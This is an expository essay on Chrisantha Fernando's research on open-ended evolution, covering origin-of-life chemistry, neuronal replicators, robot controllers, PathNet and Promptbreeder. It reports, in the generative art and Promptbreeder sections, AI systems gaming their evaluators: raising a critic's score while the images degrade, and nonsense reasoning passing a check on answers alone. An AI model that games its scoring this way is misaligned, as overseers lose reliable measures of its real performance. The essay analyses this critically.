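# Chrisantha Fernando on open-endedness as a route to more general AI

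## Open-ended evolution and Fernando's work on the origin of life

Open-endedness is the capacity of a process to keep producing interesting new things. The usual example is life on Earth, where evolution still produces new forms after some four billion years. Chrisantha Fernando, a researcher in evolutionary theory and artificial intelligence, has worked on such processes in chemistry, the brain and machine learning. A common idea in this work is that endless novelty comes from processes like evolution, which keep building on what they have already made.

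Fernando studied medicine at Oxford, took an MSc in Evolutionary and Adaptive Systems at Sussex, and then completed a PhD on simulating the origin of life with the Hungarian theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry. These details come from a speaker biography that HowTheLightGetsIn, a festival of philosophy and music, published for a 2023 event. Fernando was then at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

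### Natural selection and genetic algorithms

The biologist John Maynard Smith named three requirements for natural selection: multiplication (one entity can give rise to many), heredity (like begets like) and variation (entities differ, and some kinds are more likely to survive and multiply). Anything that meets all three is a unit of evolution, whether or not it has genes. In *Evolution before genes*, Vasas, Fernando and colleagues (2012) test chemical systems against this definition. Szathmáry (2000), in *The evolution of replicators*, uses Maynard Smith's example of fire, which is not a unit of evolution. Fire multiplies readily, but its colour and temperature depend on the conditions where it burns, not on whether a match or a burner lit it, so it has no traits to pass on and cannot adapt.

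A genetic algorithm runs the same loop in a computer. The programmer represents each candidate solution, say the dimensions of a bridge, as a string of symbols and starts with a population of random strings. The program scores each string using a rule called a fitness function, and the scores determine which strings it copies, with small random changes. It then scores the copies, and the cycle repeats for as many generations as the programmer chooses to run. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, finds the same processes in every evolutionary system, natural or artificial: an individual's behaviour is generated from its genetic description, that behaviour is evaluated, and successful individuals reproduce with variation. In a standard genetic algorithm the programmer imposes the evaluation from outside, whereas in nature it arises within the system, from food,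 weather and other organisms, and changes as they change.

Artificial evolution tends to stagnate. *Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) describes an early burst of adaptation that usually ends once the population has converged on a local optimum. A fixed fitness function contributes to this, because a population that has found a good solution has nothing further to achieve. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, also attributes the problem to the worlds in which artificial organisms live, which are mostly grids or simple physics and offer later inventions little to build on. Both works introduce systems meant to solve the problem, so their diagnoses call for some caution. In *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019), Packard, Bedau and colleagues concede that decades of research have not produced a full understanding of evolution's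 inventiveness, in biology or outside it.

### What counts as open-ended evolution

"Open-ended evolution" is a term from artificial life, the field that studies life by building lifelike systems in software, hardware or chemistry. It roughly means the continuing production of new adaptive structures with no built-in limit on diversity or complexity. López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, report that some researchers require only endless novelty, while others also require that complexity can grow without bound.

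Novelty alone is too weak a test of open-endedness, because a program that prints the whole numbers in order would pass it. Packard and colleagues discuss a less trivial case, a model by Arend Hintze that keeps generating new entities indefinitely, all of them statistically much alike. To exclude such cases, they require the new entities to be "interesting", a word they admit is vague and subjective. In one attempt to define it for patents, a new cluster of technologies counted as interesting if a learning algorithm could detect it as statistically significant. This definition works for patents but does not obviously apply to anything else. Open-endedness is also hard to measure because an observer must decide beforehand what kinds of thing to count, while an open-ended process is supposed to produce kinds that nobody listed.

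Taylor's scheme helps to show how much the disputants may be using the term "open-endedness" differently. Exploratory open-endedness recombines known parts or changes their settings, as when a new vertebrate species has a different number of vertebrae. Expansive open-endedness adds new instances of familiar concepts, such as a species that moves into a new niche. Transformational open-endedness introduces entirely new concepts, and one of Taylor's examples is winged flight. A system could show exploratory open-endedness for longer than the universe will last without ever producing a transformational change of that kind.

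### Limited and unlimited heredity

*On Creativity and Open-Endedness* (Soros, Adams and colleagues, 2024) collects several rival definitions. One of them, from Maynard Smith and Szathmáry, is exact enough to calculate with. It compares the number of possible heritable types with the number of individuals in a realistic population. Heredity is limited if the types are fewer than the individuals or about as many, and unlimited if the types vastly outnumber all the individuals that will ever exist.

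Suppose a droplet can house five independent, self-sustaining chemical cycles. Each cycle is either running or absent, and when the droplet splits, its daughters inherit whichever cycles were running. That gives 2⁵ = 32 heritable states. A population of a few hundred droplets could try all of them fairly soon, and after that evolution could only repeat earlier states.

A short strand of genetic material, 100 bases long with four possible bases at each position, has 4<sup>100</sup> possible sequences, or about 1.6 × 10<sup>60</sup>. One copy of each would together weigh tens of millions of times as much as the Sun. Since 4<sup>100</sup> equals 2<sup>200</sup>, the droplet would need 200 independent cycles to match that number of possibilities.

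Much of the strand's advantage comes from the order of its building blocks. Szathmáry shows that *n* kinds of building block can form *n*<sup>*k*</sup> sequences of length *k*, but only (*n* + *k* − 1)! / ((*n* − 1)! *k*!) different mixtures of *k* blocks if position makes no difference. For 100 bases of four kinds, that is 1.6 × 10<sup>60</sup> sequences but only 176,851 mixtures. The second figure is an upper bound for a chemical network, which can pass on only the mixtures that its own reactions hold steady. These steady states are attractors, meaning that the system returns to them after a small disturbance. A copied strand does not have this restriction, because the copying machinery works the same way on nearly any sequence.

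Unlimited heredity does not guarantee open-endedness, though. A genetic algorithm that works on strings of 200 binary digits has exactly as many possible types as the 100-base strand, and it can still converge on one answer and stop. A vast space of types makes novelty possible, but whether evolution keeps producing it also depends on what the strings can build and whether new problems keep arising in the environment.

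### Selection before genes

Modern genetic copying relies on elaborate machinery that looks like a product of evolution, so its origin is a puzzle. Some origin-of-life researchers think simple copying molecules such as RNA came first. Others, in the "metabolism-first" camp, think networks of reactions evolved before any molecule served as a template for its own copy. In his chemistry papers, Fernando examines what the metabolism-first hypothesis would require to work.

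In *Natural Selection in Chemical Evolution* (2007), Fernando and the computer scientist Jonathan Rowe simulated liposomes, tiny bubbles with fatty membranes, that grow and are broken in two by outside agitation. A rare reaction inside a liposome can set off a "chemical avalanche", a cascade of new molecules. Some of these are autocatalysts, molecules that promote their own production. Selection among liposomes preserved the autocatalysts that helped the liposome containing them, although the model included no genetic material. Fernando and Rowe associated the rival view, that chemistry organises itself into life, with Stuart Kauffman and others, and judged its principles logically flawed, or at best insufficient without natural selection.

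Their next paper, *The origin of autonomous agents by natural selection* (2008), put the argument in terms of oil droplets and stated that the autocatalyst must double at least as fast as the droplet that carries it. Otherwise it is diluted as the droplets divide. If the autocatalyst takes twice as long to double as the droplet does, each daughter starts with about 71% of what its parent started with, and after ten divisions only 3% is left. The autocatalyst must also help the droplet grow, or selection will not preserve it.

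Vasas, Szathmáry and Santos (2010), working without Fernando, reported a serious negative result in *Lack of evolvability in self-sustaining autocatalytic networks constraints metabolism-first scenarios*. They examined GARD, the leading metabolism-first model of heredity, in which a clump of fatty molecules carries information in how many molecules of each type it contains. The clump grows, its members help to recruit particular others, and it splits at random. For a small version with ten types of molecule and three molecules per clump, they listed all 220 possible compositions and calculated how often each produces itself or any other. Many clumps were as likely to produce a different composition as to reproduce their own, so selection could preserve almost nothing. When the researchers favoured a rare composition that ranked 196th of the 220, it became 20.6% more frequent but stayed near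 the bottom. When they favoured the fifth-ranked composition, the order of the top 24 did not change. A larger simulation with 100 types of molecule and 1,500 clumps responded no better.

*Evolution before genes*, by Vera Vasas, Fernando, Mauro Santos, Szathmáry and Kauffman himself, was the constructive reply. Fernando ran the simulations. The model's molecules are chains made from two kinds of unit. Chains can join or break, short chains flow in as food, and each chain has some chance of catalysing any given reaction. Kauffman had proposed that above a certain density of catalysis such a mixture produces an autocatalytic set, a collection of molecules that catalyse one another's formation from the food. The simulations confirmed that these sets form, but showed that they cannot evolve, because each network has a single attractor and always ends up there. Adding molecules that destroy other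 molecules gave the networks several attractors, but the populations mostly settled into one or wandered among them regardless of what selection favoured. This was a clear counterexample to many researchers' assumption that several attractors would be enough for selection.

Letting rare, uncatalysed reactions produce new molecules did work. Occasionally, a new molecule completes a loop that sustains itself from ingredients already present. Vasas and colleagues call such a loop, or several linked loops, a viable core, and call the other molecules whose formation it catalyses its periphery. The core acts as a genotype and the periphery as a phenotype, since any one core molecule is enough to regrow both. If the network is enclosed in a compartment that grows and splits, it meets the requirements for selection. A daughter compartment inherits the core if it receives even one core molecule, and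 otherwise loses it. Rare reactions add cores and chance losses at division remove them, and together these changes amount to mutation. In general, selection requires a network with many possible cores, inside compartments whose growth the cores affect.

The test used 100 compartments. Those with the core grew faster and became the majority. When the researchers then gave compartments without the core a 1% growth advantage, those became the most common. GARD had not shown comparable sensitivity to such an advantage.

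The demonstration is still modest. Only 5 of 460 runs, each 30,000 growth steps long, gained a new core that lasted. The test also involved a single core that was either present or absent, so it shows selection between two states, and a long accumulation of adaptations remains an extrapolation. In addition, no known chemistry of random chains has catalysts as common as the model needs. Vasas and colleagues called for experiments, and nearly a decade later Ameta, Arsène and colleagues (2021), in *Darwinian properties and their trade-offs in autocatalytic RNA reaction networks*, still described discovering autocatalytic chemistries that can evolve as a major goal of the field.

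*Evolution before genes* suggests that such chemistry, even if it exists, would not be open-ended. Each core carries one bit of heritable information, so the droplet with 32 states has a network of five cores. Adding more cores would make it harder for a daughter droplet to inherit them all. If a droplet had 200 cores, and each had an independent 99% chance of reaching a given daughter, that daughter would receive the full set only about one time in seven. In *Primordial evolvability*, Vasas, Fernando and colleagues (2015) concluded that these networks may have been stepping stones, but that true open-endedness requires a rich combinatorial chemistry controlled by information stored in templates.

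### From chemistry to minds and machines

The University of Sussex's *Chrisantha Fernando* page lists papers from 2012 on physical self-replicators, learning in chemical networks and evolutionary approaches to brain function. Fernando moved from molecules to brains by asking whether patterns of neural activity might also copy themselves. This move makes the claims considerably more consequential and easier to confuse with one another.

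The most modest claim is that evolution is a useful search method. This can be true even if every artificial evolution eventually stalls, because a search can find a good bridge design before it stalls.

The hypothesis that evolution in the brain explains the open-endedness of human thought is a much larger claim. Engineering success cannot settle it, because a method that works well in a computer may not be the one neurons use. Its defenders have to find something in the brain that multiplies, varies and passes on its traits, and show that its heredity is rich enough to matter.

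The boldest claim is that nobody can build general or superhuman AI without an open-ended process. Soros and colleagues attribute a version of it to Edward Hughes and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that open-endedness is essential for artificial superhuman intelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability across a wide range of tasks. Even many successful evolutionary programs would not prove that open-endedness is necessary, but one superhuman system built without it would refute the claim.

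## Evolving thoughts in the brain, 2008 to 2013

The neuronal replicator hypothesis is that the brain copies patterns of activity or connection, with variation, and selects among the copies, much as natural selection acts on genes. If it is right, human thought may be open-ended for the same reason that life is. Several older theories also compared the brain to evolution, but Fernando and his co-authors explained why most of them described a different process.

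### Selection without copying

The best known is Gerald Edelman's *Neural Darwinism* (1987). Edelman describes neuronal groups, sets of tightly connected cells that mostly fire together. Different groups respond differently to a stimulus. Changes in the synapses, the connections between neurons, then strengthen the groups that respond well and weaken the rest. Francis Crick, who had moved from DNA to neuroscience, could find no worthwhile analogy between this process and natural selection, but the evolutionary biologist Richard Michod thought the analogy was sound.

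Fernando, Szathmáry and Husbands (2012), in *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function*, put the disagreement down to two meanings of "selection". The wider meaning comes from George Price, whose equation describes how the average value of a trait changes:

*w̄* Δ*z̄* = cov(*w*<sub>i</sub>, *z*<sub>i</sub>) + E(*w*<sub>i</sub> Δ*z*<sub>i</sub>)

Here *z*<sub>i</sub> is the trait of item *i*, *w*<sub>i</sub> is its fitness, and the bars mark averages. The first term on the right measures how strongly fitness and the trait vary together, and the second measures any change in the trait itself. Fitness need not be a number of offspring. Suppose two neuronal groups respond equally often to a stimulus, one correctly (*z* = 1) and one wrongly (*z* = 0), so the average *z* is 0.5. If learning makes the first group respond 1.5 times as often and the second half as often, the covariance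 is 0.25 and the average rises to 0.75. This is selection in Price's sense, although the brain still contains the same two groups.

Edelman's neuronal groups satisfy Price's equation but are not units of evolution, because they do not multiply. Fernando and colleagues therefore called his theory selectionist but not truly Darwinian. They said the same of theories by Jean-Pierre Changeux, Sebastian Seung and others. They made exceptions only for William Calvin and Paul Adams, whose proposals include copying.

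The distinction between copying and strengthening matters only if copying can help a search in ways that strengthening cannot. Suppose 100 neuronal groups each try small changes and keep the improvements. When one group finds a good partial solution, only that group can build on it. If the brain could copy the good group over the poor ones, all 100 could explore from the better position, and the original would survive any change that made a copy worse. The 2012 appraisal gives examples in which parallel search works better when the searchers share information. *The Neuronal Replicator Hypothesis* adds a slower benefit, the evolution of evolvability, in which selection also shapes how the copies vary, so that later variants are more likely to be useful.

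These are advantages of an algorithm, though, and a brain can have them only if neurons are able to run it.

### How one circuit could copy another

In *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* (2008), Fernando, Karishma and Szathmáry simulated two layers of spiking neurons. The parent layer holds the circuit to be copied, and its connections stay fixed. The offspring layer starts with weak, random connections. A strong vertical connection runs from each parent neuron to one counterpart in the offspring layer. The paper compares these vertical connections to the bonds that pair the bases of two DNA strands, and the connections within a layer to the backbone that holds one strand together. Calvin's earlier scheme accounted for the pairing but not for the backbone.

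The researchers assumed a perfect one-to-one mapping between neurons in their later simulations. In six earlier trial runs, they let the mapping organise itself by a standard learning rule, and in several of them a neuron was matched to the wrong counterpart or two neurons shared one.

Copying then relies on spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a learning rule that neuroscientists have observed in real synapses. A connection grows stronger if its spike arrives just before the receiving neuron fires, and weaker if it arrives just after. In a simple example, the parent circuit is a chain in which neuron A excites B and B excites C, and their counterparts are A′, B′ and C′.

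1. Random background input makes A fire. A makes B fire, and B makes C fire.
2. The vertical connections make A′, B′ and C′ fire in the same order.
3. Because A′ fires just before B′, the connection from A′ to B′ strengthens. The connection from B′ to C′ strengthens for the same reason. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, connections between neurons whose firing is unrelated fade.
4. However, A′ also fires before C′, so a direct connection from A′ to C′ strengthens too, and the parent has no such connection.

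Other circuits produced other mistakes. When two parent neurons excite each other, for instance, the rule tends to weaken both connections in the copy.

To correct such errors, the model adds "observer" neurons that compare each offspring neuron with its parent. In these simulations, a spike took 10 milliseconds to travel within a layer and 1 millisecond to travel between layers. Ignoring the time neurons need to respond, if A fires at time zero, C fires at 20 milliseconds and C′ should fire at 21. The false shortcut makes C′ fire at about 11 milliseconds, before C has fired. This mismatch activates an observer, which weakens the connections that just drove C′. A second kind of observer strengthens the inputs to an offspring neuron that stays silent when its parent fires.

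With the timing rule alone and parent neurons firing about five times a second, the model correctly copied only 2 of the 15 three-neuron circuits. Slowing the input to about one spike a second raised this to 8, because fewer spikes coincided by chance. At the faster rate, adding both corrections gave 7 accurate copies, 5 roughly right and 3 wrong. At the slower rate, the first correction worked better alone than with the second. With error correction, the model never perfectly copied some circuits, including the chain from A to C, although it could copy a circuit in which one neuron drives two others.

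Larger circuits were worse, because activity spreads and all the neurons' firing becomes correlated. The final version adds an inhibitory neuron beside each excitatory one. The inhibitory neuron stops a spike from spreading within the layer if the excitatory neuron fired mainly because of input from that same layer. When A fires, B now fires and passes the signal up to B′, but not along to C. B activates C only when background input hits B directly, so the false shortcut never forms.

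Fernando and colleagues used this version to evolve circuits. Each offspring received one extra random synapse as a mutation. An offspring that scored higher than its parent became the new parent. Otherwise, the program erased it and tried again. A six-neuron circuit with 30 possible connections came very close to its target within 300 generations. A ten-neuron circuit with 90 possible connections reached its target in a run of 600 generations.

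Getting this far with known parts of neurons is a real achievement, but the simulation was a weak test of Darwinian search. The fitness function measured the distance from a wiring diagram that the researchers had chosen in advance. There was also only one parent and one offspring at a time. The paper notes that a single neuronal group able to undo a bad change would behave in the same way, so the simulation could not show the advantage of a population. The process may also be too slow to explain thought, since 300 generations would take about three and a half days if each took the 1,000 seconds of the earlier copying runs.

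The biology is also uncertain, because the model requires a single spike to make the next neuron fire, whereas connections between cortical neurons typically raise the chance of a spike by 0.003 to 0.2. The researchers pointed to brain states, including parts of deep sleep, in which neurons respond more readily. They also described their scheme as "maybe not even the most plausible" way for neurons to copy, and suggested that transferring patterns of activity might work better than transferring wiring.

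### Thought as chemistry

Even reliable copying would not make thought open-ended if the copied things could not be combined into new ones. In the first part of *Design for a Darwinian Brain*, Fernando (2013) stated that open-ended cognition needs a physical symbol system, which builds and transforms structures made of reusable parts. Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn had made the classic case for such systems in 1988. Fernando explained their case through chemistry, which has the same three properties they found in thought.

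Productivity means that a finite set of parts can form an unlimited number of wholes, as a limited set of atoms can form endless molecules. Systematicity means that the ability to form some combinations comes with the ability to form others, which is why chemists don't memorise a list of valid reactions and people don't learn a language from a phrasebook. Compositionality means that a part contributes roughly the same thing wherever it occurs, as hydrogen does in different molecules or a word does in different sentences.

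The paper's main evidence that people have such a system comes from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who found that seven-month-old infants could tell ABA sound patterns from ABB patterns, even with sounds they had never heard before. Marcus concluded that the infants must learn a rule with placeholders, such as "the first item is the same as the third", and criticised neural network models of the result for having the rule built in.

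Fernando then sketched how neurons might hold symbols. A symbol would be a pattern of spikes with a particular timing, and a chain of neurons would carry a string of these patterns. A detector neuron with input delays tuned to one pattern, X, would fire when X passed and replace it with another, Y. An inhibitory gate could make this rewrite rule apply only if a third symbol, T, were also present. Through a version of the timing rule from 2008, one neuron could acquire another's rewrite rule with occasional errors, so the rules could multiply and vary. Fernando acknowledged that noise in real tissue might limit how much information the patterns could carry.

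The paper's case for evolution is that a mind guessing at hidden causes has far too many possible explanations to try them all, and reusable parts let it search them in a structured way. The paper therefore calls the evolution of such structures by the brain "a promising candidate" for explaining how cognition can be open-ended. This is much more cautious than its opening claim about symbol systems.

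### A robot that invents its own games

In the second part of *Design for a Darwinian Brain*, Fernando, Vasas and Churchill (2013) tried to implement the idea in a robot. Their architecture contains controllers, called actors, built from modules that can recombine. It also generates "games", fitness functions for scoring the actors. The games evolve too, so the robot is supposed to find for itself what to get better at.

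*Action Molecule for Visual Reaching* (2013), a working note that the project put online, defines a game's fitness as the variance in the scores of the actors playing it. The idea comes from Ronald Fisher's theorem that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. If four actors all score 5, whether because the game is too hard or too easy, the variance is zero and selection cannot favour one actor over another. If they score 2, 4, 6 and 8, the variance is 5 and there is room to improve.

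This neat definition overlooks the fact that Fisher's theorem concerns heritable differences. A game of pure luck would also produce a wide spread of scores, without anyone getting better at it. Three weeks after the papers went online, *Game Evolution* (2013) described trial games in which the robot had to maximise or minimise simple combinations of its sensor readings. Trivial games of this kind proliferated, and rewarding variance did not seem enough to escape them. The note considered rewarding surprise, described the project as "back to square 1 with the reward function", and concluded that some fairly high-level sense of value would have to be innate.

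In the robot experiments, the actors evolved on tasks that people had set. *Sub project Darwinian neurodynamics* (2013) describes a small humanoid robot, a Nao, hanging in a baby bouncer while a population of ten controllers evolved to make it bounce. In one run the population settled on hopping with the left leg and hardly changed after that. *A Cognitive Architecture made of a Bag of Networks*, by Churchill, Vasas and colleagues, reported these experiments more fully the following year. When the researchers removed a cushion from under the robot's feet, its score fell sharply, then recovered and passed its earlier level. In a second bouncing experiment, which ran for 11 hours and also let the structure of the networks evolve, the best scores rose from about 5 to 8.5.

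Another task rewarded the robot for raising its upward acceleration reading, which a headstand would maximise. After 6,000 trials the best controller arched the robot's back and brought its torso closer to vertical. This controller consisted of three separate networks that scored 575, 459 and 272 alone but 807 together, so evolution had assembled parts that worked in combination. However, Churchill and colleagues stated that they had not yet achieved the project's goal of accumulating adaptations from one task to the next. A person also still had to judge what was interesting, because the procedure ran "until the behaviour is interesting, or the robot breaks or overheats".

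### Does open-ended thought need copying?

The argument from chemistry supports reusable parts but does not by itself give a reason to expect replicators. A brain could keep useful parts in memory, join them by rules, try one combination at a time and remember what worked. This method would be productive, systematic and compositional without a population of competing copies. Fernando discusses a similar method from reinforcement learning, in which an agent chunks simple actions into longer ones called "options" and reuses them. He objects that programmers usually design the options by hand and that none of the models searches for them by random variation. The objection is fair, but random search does not require replication either. The 2008 paper had already called replication the most natural way to transfer a solution, "but not the only" one.

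The 9-dot problem shows how hard it is to tell the two apart by introspection. A solver must join a three-by-three grid of dots with four straight lines without lifting the pen. Fernando reports that people seem to generate several attempts, score them by something like the number of dots covered, and vary the better ones until they suddenly find the answer. But someone who altered a single attempt while remembering earlier versions might describe the experience the same way.

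A defender of copying could answer that memory already does part of what copying does. Reusing a stored part leaves the original intact, and if better variants get reused more often, the stored parts begin to resemble a population. So the disagreement comes down to two experimental questions, whether the brain holds several variants at once and whether the better ones spread by passing their structure to others.

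There is little experimental evidence for the hypothesis. In 2008 Fernando and colleagues conceded that there was no direct evidence of brains copying circuits, and that nothing in a neural network appears to replicate. They suggested places to look, such as the loops between the hippocampus and the cortex, or the cerebellum, where a memory for an eye movement forms in one region and later moves to another. Such a transfer would fit the hypothesis, but it would be evolution only if there were competing variants. In 2012 they still described finding neuronal replicators in the brain as a challenge.

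According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, a project called INSIGHT planned to test the hypothesis with cell cultures, psychological experiments and neuroimaging. A 2018 research plan from iASK, a Hungarian institute for advanced study, still treated Darwinian dynamics in the brain as an assumption. It quoted Szathmáry as saying that it would be important "if we could show" that such dynamics help to explain insight.

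Later models addressed some of the objections to the 2008 scheme by copying patterns of activity instead of wiring. One uses a population of attractor networks, which store patterns and settle into a stored pattern when they receive a similar one. The networks produce candidate solutions, a circuit modelled on the brain's system for choosing actions selects the better ones, and working memory holds these while other networks learn them. New memories gradually overwrite old ones. Patterns can therefore multiply without a neuron-by-neuron map, and errors in recall or transmission create variation. This mechanism is more plausible in a brain than the 2008 scheme, but it remains a proof of principle, and the case for neural replicators still rests on such models.

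Large language models have since cast doubt on the other premise, that open-ended cognition needs a physical symbol system. Engineers train these neural networks mainly to predict the next piece of text, without giving them explicit rules of grammar. The networks still write new, coherent sentences and new, working programs, and they can apply a pattern like ABA to made-up words. The premise now looks wrong if it means that a designer must build in symbols and rules for manipulating them.

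A weaker reading is still possible. Language models take in and produce discrete tokens (words or parts of words) and take their own output back as input, so the text serves as a system of symbols outside the network. Training may also have produced something inside the network that works like a set of symbolic rules, as Fodor and Pylyshyn might have expected. The models also learn from an enormous quantity of human writing, far more language than Marcus's seven-month-old infants had heard.

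Language models are also hard to reconcile with the claim about copying. They can compose even though training repeatedly adjusts one large set of connection strengths, with no population of circuits competing to be copied. It is less clear whether they are open-ended, since endless new sentences might be only what Taylor calls exploratory open-endedness. Fernando's later system Promptbreeder put a language model inside an evolutionary loop in which written instructions multiply and vary. A computer can copy these instructions perfectly.

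## Fernando's work at DeepMind, 2016 to 2025

Most of Fernando's DeepMind papers set aside the question of whether neurons can copy one another and use a computer to do the copying. Each system produces variants of something, and a separate process selects which to keep. Large neural networks made the variation much easier to automate. Judging the variants proved harder, and by 2025 it had become the main subject of the work.

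### Evolving where and how a network learns

*PathNet* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2017) describes an algorithm that evolves routes through a large neural network. The network has a few layers of small modules, and a route uses only some of the modules in each layer. In the simplest version, the algorithm picks two routes at random and trains each briefly by gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a network's connection strengths (its weights) to reduce errors. It then compares their scores on the task and replaces the worse route with a copy of the better one, making small random changes to the copy. Once the population of routes has settled on a good one, the algorithm freezes that route's weights, resets the rest of the network and evolves new routes for a second task. The new routes can reuse the frozen modules.

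Fernando and colleagues called this a first step towards artificial general intelligence, which they thought would plausibly require many users to train one giant network on many tasks. The idea came from Fernando's earlier work on evolution in the brain. The gains were modest. On Atari video games, PathNet's average score while learning a second game was 1.33 times that of a network starting from scratch, compared with 1.16 times for a network that carried on training. Much of the gain came from the transfer from River Raid to Robotank, without which the averages fall to about 1.17 and 1.05. The researchers also tried 243 combinations of settings for PathNet but only 45 for the other networks, then compared the best runs from each.

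In *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (2018), Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues used evolution to choose the starting point for learning. Each individual inherits initial weights and learning settings, such as how far to adjust the weights after an error. It starts every task from those weights. Its offspring inherit mutated copies of both the initial weights and the settings, but not what it learned. Fitness is the total reward over a short life, so quick learners do best. This is the Baldwin effect, in which evolution favours individuals that learn a useful trait quickly, until the trait is partly inborn.

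The researchers compared Baldwinian evolution with Lamarckian evolution, in which offspring inherit the learned weights. One task required a simulated cheetah to run forwards in one episode and backwards in the next. The Lamarckian populations got stuck running backwards, whereas the Baldwinian ones could learn either direction within 30 simulated seconds. In another task, the target speed rose a little with each episode. Lamarckian evolution did better because the weights from the last episode were a good starting point for the next. The running-direction result rests on only two runs of each kind, but it makes sense that inheriting a finished skill is a handicap when the next task may need the opposite one.

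### Drawing machines and their critics

Nobody has a formula for scoring art in the way the researchers could score a running cheetah by its speed. Fernando, Zenkova and colleagues (2020), in *From Language Games to Drawing Games*, tried several substitutes. In one game, a drawing program was given a scene and drew something, and a second network had to determine from the drawing whether it had been given the same scene. The two networks could succeed even when the drawing looked nothing like the scene. The drawings tended towards a likeness only when the second network had already been trained on the scenes.

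To generate abstract pictures, the team wrote ten formulas for aesthetic qualities, such as entropy and self-similarity, and searched for images that scored well on them. But some of the most pleasing images came from a single drawing rule, sometimes with no scoring. Fernando and colleagues concluded that the search for hand-designed aesthetic fitness functions "may be misguided", and that building the evaluator from data was more promising.

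Fernando, Eslami and colleagues did this the following year in *Generative Art Using Neural Visual Grammars and Dual Encoders* (2021). They evolved small neural networks that draw pictures stroke by stroke. Another network, trained on 1.8 billion captioned web images, acted as the critic and scored how well a picture matched a phrase such as "tiger in the jungle". After 100,000 tournaments the system produced structured and often recognisable pictures. It also learned to exploit the critic. In a run for the word "scream", the score kept rising while the picture looked less and less like a scream to people. The researchers then randomly distorted each picture before scoring it to make this harder.

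People still chose the drawing method and the phrase, and picked from the results. Fernando, who also paints and makes prints, said his own part was to select, "and to be disappointed most of the time".

Fernando and colleagues thought the system could find new styles, such as a new way of shading, but could "only rehash existing representational conventions". It could not invent the map, for example, because its critic had learned from pictures people had already made. They expected that retraining the critic on the system's own output would make the pictures degenerate into a few repeated forms. They argued that a new convention requires reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) with "genuine behaving agents (probably humans)" whose behaviour the picture can change. This was a thought experiment, and the boundary between a new style and a new convention is not sharp, but the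 problem it describes applies to any judge that has learned only from past work.

### Promptbreeder

Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, applied evolution to the written instructions, or prompts, that people give a language model. A task-prompt, *P*, helps the model solve a problem. A mutation-prompt, *M*, tells the same model how to rewrite the task-prompt:

*P*′ = LLM(*M* + *P*)

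The plus sign means joining two pieces of text. *P* might be "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral", and *M* might ask the model to say that again in different words. The mutation-prompts change as well:

*M*′ = LLM(*H* + *M*)

*H* is a fixed instruction that the researchers wrote: "Please summarize and improve the following instruction". The system therefore changes both its prompts and the way it changes them, so its designers call it self-referential.

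A unit of evolution usually consists of two task-prompts and one mutation-prompt. The model receives a question with the first task-prompt and writes out its working, then uses the second to turn the working into an answer. The unit's fitness is the share of 100 randomly chosen training questions that it gets right. In each tournament, the program compares two units and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. The population has 50 units, each of which competes once per generation, and a typical run lasts 20 to 30 generations. At two calls to the model per question, 25 generations take about 250,000 calls, not counting those used to rewrite the prompts.

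The program picks one of nine kinds of mutation at random. Some ignore the existing prompts and ask the model for a fresh hint. Others show the model a list of prompts to continue. One of these orders the prompts from worst to best but tells the model that they run from best to worst, because otherwise the model tended to imitate the last entry too closely.

The paper shows one mutation in full, from a set of multiple-choice maths questions. The parent's working began "Solve like a pro!", included a checklist (read carefully, understand, choose wisely, double-check), and correctly gave the number of possible passwords with two letters and three digits as 26 × 26 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 676,000. The program gave the model this working and one other, told it that a friend had produced them by following an instruction, and asked what the instruction was. The model replied with a new task-prompt: "Break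 down the question and solve step-by-step", followed by a tidier version of the checklist. The researchers call this a Lamarckian mutation, because the results of using a prompt feed back into the text the offspring inherits.

The second working in this example is nonsense. The question is to find the least possible value of 89 − 9*a* for a whole number *a*, but no least value exists, and the working gives the answer first as A and then as B. It passed because the program checks only the final choice. Selection can therefore improve a prompt's score without improving the reasoning that the prompt produces.

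### What Promptbreeder achieved

Promptbreeder's best evolved prompt scored 83.9% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, without worked examples. The prompt was the word "SOLUTION" and a stray quotation mark. OPRO, a rival method for optimising prompts, had reached 80.2% with the same model by telling it to take a deep breath and work step by step. On ETHOS, a test of recognising hate speech, two long evolved prompts scored 89%, compared with 80% for a one-line prompt written by hand.

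These results came from a version of Google's PaLM 2-L that was not trained to follow instructions, so small changes in the prompt's wording could matter a great deal. The leading models of 2026 solve nearly all such word problems when simply asked.

Fernando and colleagues tested the self-referential parts by removing them one at a time, in smaller runs of 10 units and 200 evaluations. Removing any of them usually hurt performance. The one exception was on GSM8K, where drawing the first mutation-prompts at random from a list did harm. Rewriting the problem description in varied ways before evolution began helped most.

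A further test on ETHOS replaced the description of the task with the unhelpful "Solve the Problem". The full system still scored 81.6%. Without the Lamarckian mutation it scored only 64.6%, presumably because correct workings were the best remaining clue to what the task was. With that mutation kept but three other parts removed, it scored 68.7%. The researchers then restored the three in turn:

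| Part restored | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Evolution of the mutation-prompts | 70.4% |
| Varied mutation-prompts at the start | 73.7% |
| Varied task-prompts at the start | 81.6% |

Evolving the mutation-prompts, which is what makes the system strictly self-referential, added only 1.7 points. Restoring the parts in a different order might have given a different figure, but variety at the start seems to have mattered more here than improving the mutation-prompts.

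The mutation results on GSM8K are also mixed, and are weak evidence that the system was getting better at changing itself. Applying *H* to an existing mutation-prompt produced a better task-prompt 23% of the time, about twice the rate for direct rewriting. However, writing a new mutation-prompt from scratch succeeded 42% of the time, so the most effective changes did not build on earlier mutation-prompts. The best mutation-prompt in the run was *H* itself with one letter spelled differently, and the third best came almost word for word from the researchers' original list.

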